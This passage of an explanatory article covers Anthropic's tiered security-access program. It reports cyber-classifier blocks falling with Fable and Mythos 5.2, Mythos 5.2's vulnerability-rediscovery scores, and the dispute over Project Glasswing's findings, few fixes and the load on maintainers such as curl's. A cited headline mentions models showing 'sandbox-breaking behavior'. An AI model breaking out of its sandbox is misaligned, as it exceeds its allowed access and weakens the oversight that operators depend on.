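Anthropic reported progress on those classifiers on 9 November, when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cyber blocks fell by about 60% compared with Fable 5.1 in early tests across Anthropic's chat app, Claude Code and Cowork. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fable still routes requests for penetration testing and exploits to Opus 4.8.

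If this reduction came on top of the similar one that Anthropic promised between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, about 16% of the original blocks would remain (0.4 × 0.4). This is a rough estimate because the two figures cover different sets of products.

Members of the program gained access to a stronger model, Mythos 5.2. In an Anthropic test, it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Enterprise customers can also have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through Claude Security without joining the program, which may be easier for companies that only want to find and fix flaws in their own code.

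### Reactions outside Anthropic

Every tier of the new program keeps some prohibitions, and Anthropic warns members to expect mistaken blocks and refusals even on work their tier allows. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that security specialists get Claude without its filters in return for accepting closer surveillance. It is right about the surveillance for most members.

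Most of the detailed criticism has been about Project Glasswing rather than the tiers, but it is relevant to whether wider access will make software safer. When Anthropic announced the tiers, it cited Glasswing's results, including at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that partners had found between April and July and 5,500 more that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found by October, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of them, and Anthropic thinks the real total is at least five times higher.

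*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, is much less favorable. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity reviewed Anthropic's public records, which listed 37,966 reported findings, 217 of them marked as fixed. Only 15 of those fixes had been added since September, while the number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000.

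Comparing the number of fixes with all 37,966 findings makes the record look worse than it is. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in early October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, so the total evidently includes many unconfirmed findings. Garrity counted 5,276 valid and unique vulnerabilities in the part of the records that Anthropic has published. Measured against those, about 4% were fixed, which is still very low.

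The public records also leave out most of Glasswing. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly patches it, the fix never appears in those records. So Garrity's figures don't contradict the 129,000, but nobody outside the companies can check that number.

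The complaint about the burden on maintainers is harder to dismiss. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By 6 November he had analyzed 34 of them and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic had started offering open-source projects faster reports on the understanding that some would be wrong. This moves part of the checking from Anthropic's staff to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

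Anthropic acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Defense Access could help a little, because its permitted uses include checking and ranking reported flaws, and open-source maintainers can apply as individuals. A maintainer with a backlog of reports could use a stronger model to sort them, but would still have to confirm the results and write or approve the fixes.
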